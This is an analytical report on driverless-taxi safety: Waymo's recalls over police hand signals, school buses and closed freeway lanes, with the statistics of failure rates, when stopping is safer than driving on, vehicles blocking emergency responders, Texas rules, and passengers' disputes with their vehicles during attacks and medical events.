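On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another, 26E087, over a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, published by TecnoAndroid, reports that an officer signalled to a Waymo to stop and it obeyed, stopping at the line. According to AutoSpies, cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the Waymo moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

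The software detected the officer, interpreted the signal and gave it priority over any reason to proceed, but it stopped applying the instruction when the officer went out of view. A human driver knows that the order still applies when a passing truck hides the officer.

Software that works from what it currently detects has no such knowledge unless somebody builds it in, and ordinary smoothing provides very little. Take the work-zone detector that Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues built, which gives each new frame a weight of 0.3 and drops the work-zone state when the smoothed score reaches 0.45. If the score starts at its maximum of 1 and a truck then hides everything, it falls to 0.70, then 0.49, then 0.34. The state ends on the third frame. That is enough to bridge a flicker in the detector, but a passing truck can block the view for several seconds. (Waymo hasn't published how its own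 software stored the officer's signal, so this only illustrates the problem.)

The alternative is to store the order separately from the sight of the person who gave it, and to define when the order ends. A "stop" could hold until an officer waves the vehicle on, or until the officers have clearly left and traffic is following the lights again. This risks false stops. If the officer drives away while a bus is blocking the vehicle's view of him, the vehicle may wait for a signal that never comes. After a while it should contact a remote agent, who can look for the officer through the cameras. Waiting too long for a hidden officer will usually do less harm than moving too soon, since the vehicle is already standing at a stop line, where other drivers expect it to be.

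Waymo began sending out an update for this in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. The recall covered the whole driverless fleet. It is too soon to tell from the public record whether the update works.

Waymo gave NHTSA a quite different explanation for the school-bus recall of December 2025, though it looks like the same failure from outside. Vehicles that had stopped for a bus moved off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, even though the bus was in plain view.

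Waymo had designed its software not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released a version that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. With the new predictions, a vehicle waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The earlier software had also wrongly ranked making way above staying stopped, but this had caused no such trouble because the older predictions rarely triggered the rule about making way in this situation.

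Recall 25E084 covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour. The remedy, which reached the whole fleet by 17 November 2025, prioritised staying stopped for the bus over making way.

NHTSA opened a recall query, its inquiry into that remedy, on 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the remedy date, but the total number of incidents isn't public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). School districts had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

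The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. The first event that Waymo traced to the defect happened on 22 September 2025. The remedy was complete 56 days later, and the query came 354 days after that. If the fix had done nothing and incidents had continued at a steady rate, about 86% would have come afterwards, so a bare majority would be compatible with a large improvement. School holidays and fleet growth would shift that percentage in opposite directions.

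The later incidents may also have other causes, such as the remote agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. Reordering the software's priorities would not have prevented that error. Waymo told Reuters in a statement that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. But citations are a poor measure of how often violations happen, because an officer or a camera has to catch the vehicle first.

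The incidents still continued after the remedy, just as the freeway entries continued after the June recall. In both cases Waymo repaired a plausible cause and returned the fleet to service, but vehicles kept making what looked from the roadside like the same mistake, so an update can fix the fault it was written for without stopping the behaviour.

### One failure in how many?

This record could still be that of a very good driver. When Waymo suspended freeway trips in May, it said its vehicles safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day" (SFist, 2026). The 13 entries in Phoenix and the Bay Area occurred within 38 days. At 10,000 zones a day, that is 13 failures in about 380,000 zones, or 1 in 29,000. A person who drove through three work zones every day would take about 27 years to drive through 29,000.

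Waymo's figure of 10,000 isn't limited to freeway closures. It presumably includes many street works where a lane stays open and the vehicle only has to follow the cones. The figure doesn't show how often a vehicle came to a closed freeway lane or ramp that it could have entered, which is the number that matters here. The table shows how much the result depends on that number and on the choice of dates, assuming that the 10,000 figure still applied in the autumn.

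| Share of the 10,000 daily zones that were freeway closures | 11 April to 18 May (13 entries) | 1 October to 9 November (11 entries) | 25 June to 9 November (11 entries, if none came before October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 125,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 1% | 1 in 290 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 1,250 |

The eleven autumn entries alone can support a failure rate of 1 in 360 or 1 in 125,000. That range is too wide to establish the actual rate, and someone who wanted to defend or attack the company could pick the figure that suited them.

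The 38-day period starts and ends with a failure, which makes the failure rate look worse than it would over a period chosen in advance. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of April and May, so its vehicles met fewer freeway closures in those 38 days than they would have in normal service. The true failure rate for the spring is therefore higher than the table shows.

The counts also do not show whether the June remedy helped. Thirteen entries in 38 days and eleven in 40 are too similar to show a change, and the amount of freeway driving probably differed between the two periods.

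The entries were also clustered. Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days, and the three on 9 November apparently involved a single closure. Clustering is to be expected when every vehicle in a fleet runs much the same software. If one vehicle fails to recognise that a badly lit ramp is closed, the next will probably fail too, whereas human drivers differ in eyesight, attention and local knowledge.

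Waymo had eight entries in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November, then three more in the three days after the new limits. If the entries were independent, the chance of three or more in three days at the earlier rate was only about 3%, which would suggest that the limits failed badly. But if the three vehicles met the same closure, they are closer to one event than three, and the chance of at least one event in three days is about 48%. Because the entries may be bunched in this way, three days of data can't show whether the limits were useless or quite good.

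Bunching also makes it more useful for vehicles to share the closures they find. If the seven vehicles on 18 May all entered at the same place, a quick enough warning after the first might have kept the other six out, provided a person or software had detected the first entry.

Failures to notice closures also make the statistics less reliable. A vehicle that mistakes a closed lane for an open one records nothing unusual. Unless a worker, a passenger or a later review catches the mistake, a smooth drive through an empty closure could be counted among the 10,000 successes.

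The absence of crashes is weak evidence that entering closures is safe. None of the eleven autumn entries led to a collision, but the chance that an entry leads to one could still be as high as about 24%, at the 95% confidence level and on the generous assumption that the eleven were independent. Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which Rivers cites, can be true even if its vehicles enter closures too often, because crash statistics include an entry only when the vehicle hits something.

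### What would settle it

Human drivers also enter closed roads and illegally pass school buses. Some followed the Waymos onto the closed ramp in 2024, and five other vehicles passed the same Austin school bus. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the recall notice doesn't give the rate.

A fair comparison for closures would count human drivers and driverless vehicles at the same sites. Road authorities could place cameras at a sample of closed ramps and lanes and record how many of each pass and how many enter. Suppose that 20,000 human drivers pass a closed ramp overnight and two enter, while 40 driverless vehicles bound for that ramp pass it and five enter. The counts are similar, but the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 8. This comparison slightly understates the human rate, since most of the 20,000 never intended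 to use the ramp. The count should include only drivers whose route would have used the closed section, but that is hard to establish for vehicles outside a fleet.

A comparison with human drivers also depends on which humans are included. Some of the people who enter closed roads are probably drunk, and others probably see the cones and drive around them on purpose. Beating an average that includes these drivers is easier than matching the competent and careful driver in the new UN regulation.

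The same counts from other operators would show whether driverless vehicles in general have trouble with freeway closures or only Waymo's do. Comparing recalls wouldn't answer this, because a company that rarely uses freeways at night will have few entries to report, however poor its software is.

For Waymo's own fleet, the most useful check would be to compare vehicles' recorded positions with road authorities' logs of when each lane was closed. This would show how many closures the vehicles encountered, a number now missing, and find entries into closed lanes that nobody noticed. It would also find false stops, where a vehicle turned back from a lane that had already reopened. If false stops weren't counted, a company could get a perfect record on closures by making its vehicles avoid every cone.

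To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles enter fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the closures they encounter, a fleet needs about 30,000 encounters without an entry. If it encounters 100 freeway closures a day, that takes 300 days. An update to a different part of the software caused the school-bus defect, so results from one version don't automatically carry over to the next.

Waymo can gather some of this evidence while the ban lasts. In its freeway tests with specialists aboard, the software can approach real closures, and a specialist can brake before the car drives in. Waymo can count each intervention as a failure. It can also replay thousands of recorded closures against every new software version and stage rare ones, such as a traffic break at night, on a closed track. These tests don't fully match unsupervised service, but together they could catch a fault like the one in Phoenix before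 a car with that fault reaches a road crew.

The DMV will then have to decide what rate is good enough. CBS News reports that Waymo must demonstrate "effective corrective actions" before the DMV lifts the ban, but gives no required rate.

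## Is a stopped vehicle safer than a moving one?

Whether a stopped vehicle is less likely to hurt anyone than a moving one depends mostly on where it stops and how long it stays there. A vehicle often stops when it detects a closure or a fault because stopping is assumed to reduce that risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle develops a partial fault on a freeway 2 kilometres before an exit. Driving on in degraded mode carries a crash risk of 1 in 100,000 per kilometre, or 2 in 100,000 to reach the exit. Standing in a live lane carries a risk of 0.5 in 100,000 per minute. If a recovery crew takes 20 minutes, waiting there carries a risk of 10 in 100,000, five times the risk of driving to the exit. On a wide shoulder, where the risk is 0.02 in 100,000 per minute, the same wait carries a risk of 0.4 in 100,000.

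| Choice | Total risk with a 20-minute wait | Longest wait that is safer than limping to the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Limp 2 km to the exit | 2 in 100,000 | – |
| Stop in a live lane | 10 in 100,000 | 4 minutes |
| Stop on the shoulder | 0.4 in 100,000 | 100 minutes |

The right choice depends on the fault. If the fault makes driving ten times as dangerous, continuing to the exit carries a risk of 20 in 100,000, and even stopping in the live lane is safer. A vehicle that can barely steer should therefore stop where it is, while one with a dirty sensor should usually keep going until it reaches a shoulder.

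The comparison treats all crashes as equally bad, which favours stopping in the lane. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour hits a stationary vehicle with a speed difference of 65 and one still moving at 35 with a difference of 30, so the crash with the stationary vehicle involves nearly five times as much energy. The comparison also leaves out anyone the stopped vehicle delays.

### A pedestrian under the vehicle

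In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it. Cruise suspended its driverless service nationwide that month.

Tandon and colleagues use the case as an example of a sudden stop that made things worse, but the dragging happened because the vehicle moved again, leaving its first stopping place to reach what would normally be a better one. Here the live lane was the right place to stay, even though the table ranks it as the worst choice.

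The case therefore shows the danger of pulling over rather than of stopping. A vehicle that may have hit someone should stay put until it or a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath. Its sensors may not help much, since they are mainly there to cover the road around the vehicle.

### A hundred vehicles at once

In spring 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the internet company Baidu stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and Baidu had no immediate comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.

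One vehicle stopped after turning a corner, and its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out without help. Passengers on the ring road had to choose between two dangers, staying in a stopped vehicle or walking through fast traffic, without knowing how long the wait would be.

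Police reported no injuries, but that is weak evidence that the stops were safe. If 100 vehicles had each stood in a live lane for 30 minutes, at the invented rate of 5 crashes per million minutes stopped, the chance of any crash would have been about 1.5%. Even at ten times that rate, the chance of no crash would have been 86%.

It isn't clear whether the Wuhan vehicles could have limped anywhere. A vehicle whose driving system has failed completely may only be able to brake, leaving no choice between limping and stopping. It would need an independent backup system to steer to the side.

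### An ambulance in Austin

Early on 1 March 2026 a gunman opened fire at a bar in downtown Austin, killing three people and injuring 15. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. A local emergency medical commander told city committees that a Waymo stopped in the middle of a nearby street about eight minutes later and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route, The Austin Chronicle reported.

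The vehicle was on its way to pick up a passenger and had stopped sideways while attempting a U-turn, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a bystander's video and scanned a QR code on the vehicle to reach Waymo's specialists.

Accounts differ on what happened next. KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reports that the officer moved the vehicle within two minutes of arriving. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that the officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and got staff to move the car to a parking garage. Natario's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (2026) reports that the officer got into the vehicle, which fits KSAT's account better. The difference matters because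 if an officer drives the car, the software doesn't need to find a way out.

Local emergency officials said the encounter did not significantly hinder their response. Tandon and colleagues classify the stop as fallback behaviour, but the vehicle may have got stuck halfway through its turn rather than stopped for safety. If so, the case is evidence of a problem with turning in a crowded street, not with a policy of stopping when in doubt.

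After a deadly gas explosion in Dallas in late May, a vehicle held up responders for longer. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reports a delay of more than three minutes.

Such delays could outweigh the crash risk. Suppose that one stop in 10,000 delays an ambulance by two minutes, and that each minute lowers the patient's chance of survival by one percentage point. The delays would then add 0.2 deaths per 100,000 stops. If one in 100 of the live-lane crashes in the earlier example is fatal, the crashes would add 0.1. These numbers are also invented, but if the real ones are similar, a designer who counts only crashes could choose the wrong place to stop.

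### The July letter and what followed

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about what he called a clear pattern of interference with police and other responders. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and pointed out that human drivers who impede responders face fines and even jail.

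A vehicle that drives into an emergency scene should have stopped earlier, while one that blocks an ambulance should have kept moving or pulled in somewhere else. If developers responded to the letter by making their vehicles stop at the first sight of flashing lights, they would prevent some intrusions but cause more blockages. The letter doesn't include a count of either, so developers can't use it to judge which is the bigger problem.

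Morrison promised meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company whose vehicle obstructed responders, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

The package of measures NHTSA announced on 30 July was mostly about speeding up deployment. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. The package also included the consultation on voluntary guidance, which covers emergency responders among other topics. Members of Congress introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines, geofencing and enforceable performance standards. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous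 Vehicle Framework* (2026). Binding national standards are therefore probably some years away.

On 14 September, a hotel guest filmed another encounter, a standoff between an empty Waymo and an Austin fire engine at the hotel's driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026).

California has gone further and will fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The limit seems very generous. The blockages in Austin and Dallas lasted only a few minutes, so neither would have led to a fine. A company could avoid fines by sending someone to collect each stranded vehicle within half an hour, without changing where its vehicles stop.

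### Texas's rules

Both incidents happened in Texas, which has since begun enforcing new rules for driverless fleets. Legislators passed the underlying act in 2025, before either incident, though some coverage, including EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), presents the rules as a response to the blocked responders.

Texas has required companies to have state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially since 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The vehicles must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails and can no longer drive. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* defines that condition as a stopped state that reduces the risk of a collision, a definition similar to J3016's.

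The definition doesn't cover where the vehicle stops. A vehicle that stops and blocks the only route to a burning house could meet the definition if nobody is likely to hit it.

The act does require each company to give the state a plan with instructions for emergency workers on how to contact a fleet support specialist, recognise whether the ADS is engaged, and get the vehicle off the road or tow it. But a firefighter can't be expected to remember every plan, since Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 as of February 2026, including separate ones for different vehicles from the same company.

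The state motor vehicle department has limited power over a company whose vehicles keep stopping in bad places. It may act on safety grounds only if a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and its operation endangers the public, which the act ties to serious bodily injury. The department would probably struggle to meet that test if a vehicle delayed an ambulance by two minutes and officials concluded that no patient was harmed. Even when the test is met, the company first gets a reasonable period to correct the problem.

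Police can still enforce traffic law, and the company receives the citation. A citation may be the more practical sanction for an ordinary blocked street, since it doesn't require proof that anyone was likely to be seriously hurt. Texas cities can't add their own rules, because the act bars them from regulating automated vehicles.

### When slowing down is not enough

Some vehicles have caused harm by failing to stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going.

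That day Waymo restricted where and when its vehicles could drive if faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall. The report to NHTSA (26E026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo warned that a vehicle entering floodwater could lose control. Al-Shorouk reports that floodwater swept away an empty Waymo in San Antonio.

Limping on at low speed makes sense when the danger comes from the vehicle's own fault, because the vehicle has more time to react and a crash would be less severe. It helps much less when the danger is a fixed place ahead, such as deep water, because a vehicle that slows to 15 miles an hour still drives into it. Braking from 40 miles an hour at 4 metres per second squared would stop the vehicle in about 40 metres, and it could then turn round.

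Waymo's recall report gives no cause. Designers may have made the software less likely to stop on faster roads, where another driver might hit the vehicle from behind. That would be a reasonable general policy that lacked a needed exception, much like Cruise's policy of pulling over. The initial remedy avoided the choice between stopping and continuing by using weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from roads that might flood. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

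Vehicles also stopped too little in the school-bus violations. One driverless car in Austin stopped briefly for a bus and then moved off while a pupil was crossing the street, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anyone who wants vehicles to stop less often has to explain how they would still stop for a pupil in that situation.

### What a list of bad stops can show

*When Stopping Fails*, a 2026 survey by Tandon and colleagues, is the strongest recent criticism of stopping by default. They argue that a stop may reduce the vehicle's crash risk but shift danger and work to other people. Their main evidence is a table of 11 incidents, and they don't explain how they chose the incidents.

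Five of the 11 come from one California State Assembly committee hearing in April 2024. One involves a food delivery robot, not a car. Four are not really bad stops: a car driving without headlights, the dragged pedestrian, a car that drove away from police, and cars that drove through emergency scenes into downed wires. The last two might have gone better if the cars had stopped and stayed there.

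Tandon and colleagues call the collection a small sample that isn't comprehensive, but they intend it to be representative of the problems vehicles have in dealing with people. Showing that it is representative would require a larger set of incidents to compare it with, and they acknowledge that no central reporting system exists to provide one.

Even a complete list of bad stops would not show whether stopping is safer than driving on, because it would leave out the crashes that stopping prevented. When a stop prevents a crash, there is usually nothing to report except a delayed passenger. Suppose two fleets each make 10,000 safety stops, of which 20 cause a crash or block an ambulance. Driving on would have caused 200 crashes in the first fleet and two in the second. Stopping is clearly the better policy in the first fleet and probably the worse one in the second, but both fleets would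 report 20 bad stops.

The survey does support the narrower conclusion that a stopped vehicle is not always safe. A few well-documented cases are enough to show this, and the table includes several. In 2023, for example, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach, bunched together in the travel lanes of a neighbourhood with narrow streets. Tandon and colleagues still want vehicles to stop, but in better places, and to respond to people who need them to move.

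### Choosing a better place

In the hypothetical comparison, a minute stopped in the live lane is 25 times as dangerous as a minute stopped on the shoulder. Choosing a better place to stop could therefore reduce harm far more than stopping slightly less often.

A vehicle could choose where to stop by adding the risk of driving to each place to the risk of waiting there, including the chance of blocking someone. Fire station exits, hospital entrances and narrow streets with no other way through would have a high total risk even when traffic is light. A city could supply most of these locations as map data. Near an emergency, the vehicle would also have to work out which way the next fire engine is likely to come, which is much harder.

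A vehicle that has stopped in a lane can often move out of it before waiting for help. At 6 kilometres an hour, the EU legal limit for such moves, it covers 30 metres in 18 seconds. Even if crawling were ten times as dangerous per minute as standing still, the move would add a risk of 1.5 in 100,000, compared with 10 in 100,000 for a 20-minute wait in the lane. But the vehicle must first confirm that the way is clear and that nobody is underneath it.

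### Letting responders move it

Responders can also move the vehicle themselves, as the officer in Austin apparently did. This is better than waiting for the company to send someone, but it takes police time. After the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, more than 60 Waymos had to be moved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*. If each took two minutes to move, the work took more than two hours, not counting the time to reach them.

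The procedure also has to be easy to remember. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, told the newspaper he wants one standard way to immobilise a vehicle, open its doors and contact its remote staff. He doesn't think firefighters on a four-minute response can look up which company's vehicle is in front of them. A common procedure would probably help responders more than 18 separate plans, though it would need protection against impostors trying to take a vehicle.

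Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, objects for a different reason. He argues that companies have less incentive to solve the problem when public workers remove the vehicles. A city could address this by charging companies for each removal, if state law allows it.

It would be quicker still if the vehicle obeyed an officer who waved it forward. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. But the tests used a limited set of standard gestures in controlled conditions, and an officer at a shooting may be shouting and pointing in the dark. The officer still needs a way to drive the vehicle manually when the software can't reliably interpret those signals.

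### What to count

Four kinds of data would do much to settle whether stopping is safer. Rates need to be separate for live lanes, shoulders and parking places, because an average over all stops would hide the effect of where the vehicle stops, which matters most.

| Data needed | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| Secondary crashes per stop and per minute stopped | Company records and police crash reports |
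| Crashes per kilometre in degraded mode | Company records |
| Responders blocked per stop, and for how long | Vehicle positions matched with ambulance and fire engine positions |
| Harm that would have followed if the vehicle had driven on | Inspections of faulty vehicles and simulations of recorded scenes |

Secondary crashes include any crash that the stopped vehicle helps cause, such as one between two cars swerving around it. A count based only on damaged robotaxis would miss such a crash, and the police report may not mention the robotaxi.

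The last row is the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the stop. Mechanics can establish whether a brake was really failing, and engineers can simulate the next few minutes with the vehicle still moving. The simulation is only as good as its assumptions about how other drivers behave, but rough estimates would be more useful than the current lack of reporting on successful stops.

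Crashes are also so rare that counting enough of them would take a long time. At the invented rate, a 20-minute stop in a live lane leads to a crash once in 10,000 stops, so a fleet would need about 100,000 such stops to record ten crashes. Hard braking and swerving by other drivers are much more common, and the stopped vehicle's sensors can record them. Before using these near misses in place of crashes, researchers would have to check that places with many of them also have more crashes.

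A company could learn faster by comparing two policies when its engineers can't tell which is safer. For a minor sensor fault on a city street, half the fleet might pull over at the nearest legal space while the other half continued slowly to a quieter side street. The company would then compare crashes, near misses and blocked vehicles between the groups. It should not run such a trial for failing brakes, because the case for stopping is already strong.

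Outside researchers would also need access to the records. Cruise did not fully disclose the dragging at first, according to Tandon and colleagues' table. A company that decides which stops to report can make either policy look safe.

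## Who is right when passenger and vehicle disagree?

Companies hold most of the recordings that would show whether the passenger or the vehicle was right in a disagreement. The public mostly has what passengers told reporters, sometimes backed by a video, a police report or an official filing. A passenger may also be right about the danger but want a manoeuvre that would make it worse.

### Elliot Slade on the closed freeway

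On the night of 18 May 2026, Slade and his fiancée were riding home in a Waymo from San Mateo to San Francisco. Johns (2026), in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, reports that they had been on Highway 101 for about five minutes when the vehicle reached roadworks. By Slade's account, it tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and accelerated. He says he saw signs, lights and cones, and that a highway patrol car followed them with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, he estimates that the vehicle drove along the closed lane at 70 miles an hour for roughly 20 seconds. It then left the freeway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood.

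Waymo's recall report to NHTSA supports the central part of this story, listing seven vehicles that entered closed Bay Area freeway lanes that day. It doesn't identify Slade's ride, but his vehicle was very probably one of the seven. The evidence for the speed, the 20 seconds and the shouting is his own account and some short videos.

Slade was therefore almost certainly right that the lane was closed. If his description is accurate, a prompt stop would also have been the better choice. At 70 miles an hour, a vehicle covers about 630 metres in 20 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the EU's normal limit for a minimal risk manoeuvre, would have stopped it in about 8 seconds and 120 metres. A closed lane is a better place to stop than an open one because ordinary traffic isn't using it, and the officers behind apparently wanted the vehicle to stop. The construction trucks were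 a hazard, but passing them at 70 was probably more dangerous than stopping near them.

He probably didn't have a control that could produce one. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the passenger safety plan Waymo submitted to California's Public Utilities Commission that January, describes a "Pull over" button on the vehicle's screen and in the phone app. After a passenger presses it, the vehicle announces that it is looking for a safe spot, and the passenger can cancel. The software weighs safety, parking law, the passenger's convenience and the effect on traffic.

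Neither interview establishes whether Slade pressed the button. Pressing it might well have changed little about how the vehicle drove, because leaving the freeway and parking on a quiet street is a reasonable response to a request to pull over. The software also had to choose the stopping place using the same model of the road that had led it into the closure. An emergency stop that could halt the vehicle in its own lane would have suited him better.

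He seems to have tried to call for help, because he told CBS News that "no one was picking up". According to Waymo's plan, staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. Even an answer within that time could have come 40 seconds after the vehicle stopped speeding. The couple did not hear from a representative until the vehicle had parked, when she asked whether they wanted to continue the journey.

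It is unclear what part remote staff played. According to SFist, a second video from Slade shows that a remote operator took over before the incident, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has confirmed this. If the operator was steering at freeway speed, that would conflict with Waymo's rules, which allow staff to reposition a vehicle only at very low speed over a very short distance. The video may instead show a notice that the vehicle was receiving remote advice, which could still have been wrong. The recall report identifies the software as the cause and doesn't mention advice from remote staff.

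### When the remote advice was wrong

Remote advice did make things worse in an earlier incident involving traffic cones. In 2021 a Waymo carrying Joel Johnson in Chandler, Arizona, came to cones across the lane it was going to turn into. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo taxi gets stuck in Chandler traffic, runs from support crew* reports that the car stopped halfway between lanes, then backed up and blocked a whole lane. It drove away when a support crew had almost reached it. Waymo told Johnson that a remote specialist had given "incorrect guidance".

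Johnson could not stop the vehicle from the back seat. Apparently, nobody at the company commanded it to halt so that the crew could take over, which surprised Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*. Halting the vehicle would have left it in a lane, but it was already stopping there, and someone can get into a vehicle that stays where it is and drive it away.

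A passenger can also recognise an error without understanding its cause. Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, reports on a man whose vehicle kept driving in circles.

### When people attack the vehicle

When passengers are under attack, the problem is usually that the vehicle won't move. In the best-supported case, from January 2026, Doug Fulop and two others were riding through San Francisco at night when a man walked in front of their Waymo, turned back and began screaming at them. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that the man punched the windows, tried to lift the vehicle and open its locked doors, and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot.

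The passengers called 911 and Waymo. Waymo's staff told them the company wouldn't direct the vehicle to drive away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the vehicle to leave. A police report supports Fulop's account. Waymo said its staff had stayed on the phone throughout and that such events were rare.

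The attacker didn't get in, so the advice to stay put worked that night, but it might have failed on another. Fulop believes the man would eventually have broken a window if he had kept hitting the same one.

Sherman Watson's experience in May 2026 was apparently worse. According to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), Watson says he spent about ten minutes in the front passenger seat while two vandals attacked the vehicle and shattered its windshield. He says he couldn't sound the horn or get support staff to move the vehicle. Under Waymo's plan, written four months earlier, riders in such situations may receive an on-screen option to honk. Either the option didn't appear, it didn't work, or Watson didn't find it.

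The vehicle's recording could probably settle the matter, but Waymo refused to give it to him, saying he had no proper legal justification for the request. Police classed the attack as malicious mischief, and Barmann reports that they can't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wants to press charges. Waymo therefore controls the best evidence on whether its decision to keep the vehicle stationary was wise.

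SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether Fulop's vehicle should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. Much depends on where the attacker was standing. If he was in front of the bumper, driving forward would have hit him. While he was punching a side window, the road ahead may have been clear, but driving off could still have injured him if he was holding a door handle or had a foot near a wheel.

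A rule that keeps the vehicle still whenever anyone is close treats a person beside it the same as a person in front of it. The vehicle could instead check whether anyone is in its path, and creep away at walking pace once an attacker has moved to the side. The passenger would report that the attacker is dangerous, since the software may not recognise this, and the sensors would track where he is, since she may not see him in the dark. Some people would still be at risk, such as a bystander trying to pull the attacker away. The company would also have to guard against passengers who describe a harmless protester as an attacker because they want to leave.

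Some passengers in similar situations were content to stay put. Anders Sorman-Nilsson told Griffith that five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They left after around five minutes. He felt safe because the cameras were recording, and he thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Amina Green, whose Waymo stood still in 2024 while two men blocked it and harassed her, said she "felt like a sitting duck" but still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing with a human driver. This general comparison doesn't show that she would have turned down a safe way to drive off.

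Whether stopping is the right command also depends on whether the attacker is inside or outside the vehicle. If another passenger becomes violent, stopping lets the victim get out, but if the attacker is in the street, stopping gives him more time to break in. Waymo's plan says that staff who learn of possible criminal behaviour by a rider will end the trip so that the vehicle can pull over, and will call 911.

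### Births and passengers who don't respond

In December 2025 a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in a Waymo. The Los Angeles Times reports that the vehicle detected "unusual activity", and that a remote agent called to check on her and contacted 911. It was at least the second birth in a Waymo, after one in Phoenix. Both passengers might reasonably have wanted the vehicle to hurry, carry on or stop, though neither case was clearly a disagreement.

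Waymo passengers can dial 911 or contact support through the screen. Zoox passengers can press an emergency call button above them, on the screen or in the app, and a representative contacts the emergency services if necessary. A Waymo passenger can also change the destination to a hospital during the trip, if the hospital is in the service area and she can still use the screen or her phone. The section of Waymo's plan on medical events describes agents calling 911 to the vehicle's location but doesn't mention them redirecting the vehicle to a hospital.

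Staying put is sensible if the hospital is 20 minutes away and an ambulance is nearby, because the ambulance crew need to know where to meet the patient. If the hospital is two minutes away, the vehicle should keep going. An agent that has a map and can talk to the dispatcher could make that choice better than a passenger in pain or a fixed rule.

An unconscious passenger can't choose anything. Austin recorded 99 calls about passengers who didn't wake during Waymo's first nine months there, according to Roger Patterson, a commander with the local emergency medical service. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco hasn't released figures. If an agent can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital.

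About 32 crews therefore go out unnecessarily for each passenger who needs a hospital. That is a heavy burden on an ambulance service, but it would be hard to defend leaving that passenger asleep. A more reliable way to detect breathing from a distance would reduce needless calls without leaving anyone who needs help.

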